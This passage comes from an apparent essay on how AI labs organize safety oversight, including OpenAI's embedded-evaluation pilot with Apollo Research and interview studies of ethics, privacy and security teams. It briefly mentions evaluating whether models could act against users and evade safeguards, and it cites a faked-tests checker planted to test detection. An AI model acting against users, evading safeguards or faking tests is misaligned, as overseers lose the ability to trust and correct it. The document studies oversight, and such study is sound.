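The restrictions on conversation drew the most criticism. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion. None of the four can use OpenAI's internal Slack chat, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She told NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

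The Hugging Face incident lends some support to her argument, because a team inside OpenAI had noticed strange behaviour weeks before the breach. An assessor limited to a list of approved contacts might have spoken to every expert on model alignment without meeting that team. With access to a chat channel, the assessor might have come across the team's warning by accident.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had set a higher standard in October, when it wrote that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI could often approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assignment was less expansive than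 the one it had proposed.

Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

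OpenAI has reasonable grounds for some limits. A chat system contains personal matters, commercial secrets and safety warnings, and outside assessors may also work for rival labs. The company's list of what it offers, quoted by ITPro, includes source code and training data that few outsiders have ever seen at a leading lab. But the reasons for limits don't explain why assessors should need the company's involvement before speaking to an employee who brings them a safety concern. OpenAI could protect its secrets by limiting what assessors publish, as it already does.

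The restrictions may already be affecting the results. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. If the report is right, Apollo could spend four months inside the company and still lack the evidence to answer its main questions of whether the models could act against users and whether safeguards would detect it.

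Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the project. An employee whose manager denies her access to a log file or computing power usually has no such right. A lab could give its safety staff something similar by recording every refused request, with the reason, and sending the list to a board committee each quarter. The committee would then know which questions nobody had been able to investigate.

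## What studies of ethics, privacy and security teams show

Large technology companies also employ specialists in AI ethics, privacy and software security, and researchers have interviewed many of them. They have much the same problem as safety staff at an AI lab, because they want changes to products that other people control. Studies of these specialists come closest to comparing the four arrangements, although most of the evidence is their own accounts of their work, given in interviews.

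### How AI ethics staff persuade product teams

Researchers in three studies asked AI ethics staff what helped or hindered them. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd did fieldwork in Silicon Valley and interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large companies or had made it a personal mission. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, including four who worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics.

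Many of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hardly belonged to any structure. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their normal jobs. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model their company was about to deploy, and the company set up a full-time team in response to their results. Shared responsibility can therefore work when somebody cares enough to act. But many volunteers struggled to get credit for this work in their performance reviews, and one interviewee said that colleagues responded to new concerns by asking, "Whose job is this?"

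Ali and colleagues found that engineers and managers mostly welcomed ethics staff but then told them there was no time before the launch. Product managers controlled the time and money needed to collect better data or test a model for unfairness, so they gave up nothing by agreeing with ethics staff until someone asked for more time.

A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some ethics teams are isolated simply because other employees don't know they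 exist.

Ethics staff had more success when they joined a project early, while its direction was still open. Some also avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. That approach works as long as the safer product is also the better one. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting it, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

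The most direct evidence about embedding comes from Rakova and colleagues. Specialists in product teams said they often had to describe their achievements in the team's usual measures, such as clicks, new users or the share of customers who leave. A specialist who stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice may not improve any of these measures, and may even worsen them. She can therefore get a poor performance review even if she is included in every meeting.

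Metcalf and colleagues heard some disagreement among ethics staff about whether they should report to an executive who faces inward, such as the chief technical officer, or outward, such as the chief lawyer. One research leader thought the process itself mattered more, since "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to" if it only gets in the way.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies where product teams had to complete an assessment at the start of a project and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. These interviewees mostly liked the system. Metcalf and colleagues worried that ticking the boxes on a checklist can create the illusion that a team has dealt with ethics. Interviewees in the later study by Ali and colleagues offered a partial answer, saying that a checklist is useful if it brings in an expert who can ask further questions.

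Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 13 groups redesigned an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI and had no products to ship, so the exercise shows what people in the field want but doesn't test whether it would work.

### Reorganizations and personal risk

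Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganizations made ethics work harder. The intern at the engagement-driven company had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had tried. Ethics staff seldom had the authority to order a change, so they depended on knowing which manager would listen and which engineer others trusted, and a reorganization could suddenly make that knowledge useless.

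Moving safety staff therefore disrupts their work, whichever arrangement the lab moves to. If a lab dissolves a central group and re-creates one two years later, its specialists may spend much of that time finding out whom to talk to. The first months after a reorganization are also a poor guide to how well the new structure works, since the staff may have lost influence only because they are new to their colleagues.

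Speaking up was also risky. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He expected that he would discover a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he had realized nothing would protect him. He added that people in this position were often too junior to make such decisions. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalized groups faced the most pressure, partly because their experience of discrimination made it harder to stay silent.

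People who had bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to researchers, which would make these accounts too negative. But many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and some of them may have had worse experiences.

These studies also provide little evidence about long-term safety research. Rakova and colleagues excluded people who only did research, so their findings don't cover groups like OpenAI's Superalignment team. Much of the work they describe concerned fairness, and product teams often expected that work to make their models less accurate. Safety staff who work on RLHF may find engineers easier to persuade, because RLHF can make the model better.

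### Privacy officers and the engineers below them

Research on privacy gives more support to a particular structure. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, conducted almost 100 interviews with leading corporate privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals in five countries. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous, while companies in France and Spain tended to concentrate on compliance.

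Mulligan explained in *Operationalizing Privacy* that successful privacy officers had some staff of their own but left much of the work to a looser network of employees in the business units, an arrangement close to hub-and-spoke. The officers needed access to top executives, and the business units were responsible for specific requirements.

In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Bamberger and Mulligan wrote that daily privacy work "requires trusted insider status, not independence". Part of their evidence came from privacy officers in US government agencies, who had to assess new projects while colleagues were still designing them. One said that a totally independent officer "can't get in the tent". They also warned that an officer who fights over strategy at the top may lose the trust she needs lower down. They still wanted somebody to raise privacy at the top, because executives' decisions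 there could harm it most.

For *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018), law professor Ari Waldman instead interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months, as well as 14 lawyers at private firms. The article is based on the technologists who had worked at high-tech companies. Many had never used the checklists and assessments that privacy officers described, because their company had none or nobody had told them. Eleven remembered discussing privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Independent privacy departments were especially likely to leave design teams alone, and engineers without privacy training then made privacy decisions as they went along.

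Waldman's later research was bleaker. *Designing Data-Extractive Technologies* (Waldman, 2021), a chapter of his book on the industry, argues that companies had enlisted even self-described privacy advocates among their employees to help collect more data. According to ZDNET, he also watched design teams repeatedly exclude privacy staff. Waldman thus found signs, in the same industry, of both the isolation that critics of standalone groups predict and the capture that critics of embedding predict.

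Both sets of findings can be true, partly because the researchers asked people at different levels. For example, a company might have 400 design teams of equal size and 20 privacy specialists, each of whom can work closely with five teams. The chief privacy officer can truthfully describe a network that reaches 100 teams, but an engineer picked at random for an interview has a 75% chance of being on one of the other 300.

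Engineers can also interpret a rule differently from the people who set it. The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed thought privacy meant respecting customers' expectations and earning their trust. Many of the engineers in Waldman's study thought it meant encryption, or telling users what would happen to their data. An engineer told to protect privacy might encrypt everything, collect far more data than users expect, and sincerely report that he has complied. Engineers could similarly misapply a lab's rule that models should be "honest" if they think it refers only to factual errors.

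Waldman thought the privacy officers were sincere but that their ideas had not yet spread through their companies. He did not claim to have refuted the earlier research, and he warned that his interviewees did not represent all engineers. Bamberger and Mulligan had sought out leaders in the field, so they could learn how respected privacy officers explained their success but would have missed a company that copied the same structure and failed.

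The two accounts also agree that outside pressure matters. Some privacy officers owed their jobs to action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They credited the agency, data-breach laws, campaigners and the press with making companies take privacy seriously. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at making privacy part of design. If a regulator's fine leads a company both to appoint a powerful privacy officer and to treat its users better, observers may credit the new structure with an improvement that the fine caused.

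### Security champions and the BSIMM surveys

Ethics staff often told Ali and colleagues that they envied companies' formal security checks. But the researchers cited earlier studies showing that security and privacy both still depend on individual advocates in software teams. Formal checks have evidently not removed the need for someone who knows the code and will ask questions about it.

The best-known survey of how companies organize security work is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). It began in 2009 with nine companies and later covered more than 100. Assessors check each company against a long list of security activities, such as training developers, reviewing code or building a network of security champions. A company can then see which activities it does less often than others in its industry.

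BSIMM measures companies' security activities, not whether those activities make software more secure. A network of champions is one of the activities, so a company gets credit simply for having one. Companies with many activities may also be richer, more heavily regulated or more worried about attack. Participants typically already have a central software security group, so the survey is a poor guide to how a company would do without one.

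Security researchers could measure outcomes more easily than most. They could count the serious flaws that reach customers and the days a company takes to repair them, before and after it appoints security champions. These figures can still be hard to interpret, because a company that looks harder will find more flaws. If the number of known flaws rises from 20 to 30 in the champions' first year, the software may have become worse, or the company may have found ten flaws it would otherwise have missed.

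### Why the evidence does not settle the question

Companies choose their structures, and those that care most about safety may choose differently from the rest. In an invented group of ten labs, five care about safety and act on 60% of their specialists' objections, while the other five act on 20%, regardless of structure. Four of the labs that care about safety use hub-and-spoke and one embeds its staff. Of the other five, one uses hub-and-spoke and four embed their staff. Hub-and-spoke labs then act on an average of 52% of objections, and labs with embedded staff on 28%. A researcher who compared only these averages would see a large advantage for hub-and-spoke, although the difference comes entirely from which labs chose it.

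Outsiders also hear more about failures than successes. Metcalf and colleagues noted that companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch, so the industry learns mainly from public scandals. This probably makes all safety staff look less effective than they are, especially embedded staff, whose informal successes often leave no record.

AI labs disclose too little for outsiders to correct for these problems. They don't usually publish how many objections their safety staff raise or how managers respond. Interview studies can't easily supply this information, because researchers have to promise anonymity to get people to talk. Ali and colleagues concealed the names of their interviewees' companies, so readers can't match a frustrated specialist's account to a particular organizational structure or to the resulting product.

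Influence is also difficult to measure. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Because the figure counts auditors, not recommendations, it would include an auditor whose client accepted 49 recommendations out of 50 as well as one whose client ignored all 50.

Counting accepted recommendations would be a better measure, though a specialist could raise the count by recommending only changes the team already wants. She could also have a lot of influence without making any recommendations, if engineers drop bad ideas because they know she would object.

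### A study that would do better

A lab could get much better evidence by logging serious safety objections before and after it reorganizes. Each entry would give the date, the stage of development, the fault, the change the specialist wanted and the outcome. The lab would also need to estimate what would have happened without the specialist. To help with this, the manager in charge could write down what he intends to do before safety staff comment on a training plan or a release. If he later does something else, researchers can ask whether the objection was the reason.

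The log should include teams that the lab has not yet reorganized, because a new law, a public scandal or some other change may coincide with the reorganization. The figures below are invented.

| | Objections before | Led to a change | Objections after | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that received embedded staff | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Teams that kept central reviewers | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

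The success rate rose by 20 percentage points in the reorganized teams and by 10 in the others, so the best estimate of the reorganization's effect is the difference:

(60 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 10 percentage points

However, the embedded staff raised far fewer objections, and the number that led to a change fell from 40 to 36. They may have settled more problems in conversation before anybody needed to log them, or they may have stopped raising objections that their managers would dislike. Outside testers could check a random sample of models from both groups for faults that nobody had logged. The embedded staff's models should have fewer serious faults than the other group's if the staff were settling problems early, and more if they had given up on difficult objections.

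A 10-point difference could easily be due to chance with so few objections. The researchers would need about 760 objections in each of the table's four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size by the usual statistical standard, and more if objections from the same team tended to have the same outcome. A single lab may not log that many serious objections in several years, so several labs would have to use the same form and definition of "serious". People who don't know which team an objection came from should rate how serious it is.

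The researchers could learn more from a small sample by planting the same fault in different teams' trial runs, using runs that will never become products. The fault could be a checker like the one in the faked-tests example. They would record how long each team took to notice it, whom the team told and whether anybody changed the training. A few senior people would have to know about the exercise so that they could keep the fault from spreading to a real model.

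Choosing teams at random would deal with the problem that keen managers may volunteer for embedded staff. A lab with 20 teams could give embedded staff to ten of them this year and to the other ten next year. This should not seem strange to a technology company. The intern with three bosses told Ali and colleagues that his employer's culture encouraged people to test the organization chart constantly, as they would a website. But an experiment on safety staff needs teams that don't change, a measure other than revenue or clicks, and enough time for people to get to know each other.

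The log would be unreliable if people had reasons to distort it. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding employees for having no accidents can lead them to stop reporting accidents. Praising managers for receiving few objections would likewise lead to underreporting, and praising specialists for raising many would produce trivial ones. Amy Edmondson, who studies how people speak up at work, told the workshop that employees also keep quiet because they fear looking incompetent or negative. Outside researchers should therefore keep the log, hide names from managers and get the lab's agreement in advance to publish the totals, whatever the results.

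The lab would have to start the log at least several months before it announced a reorganization. Nobody can reliably recall a year of objections, particularly spoken ones, and after the announcement, employees' opinions of the plan may affect how they remember the old arrangement.
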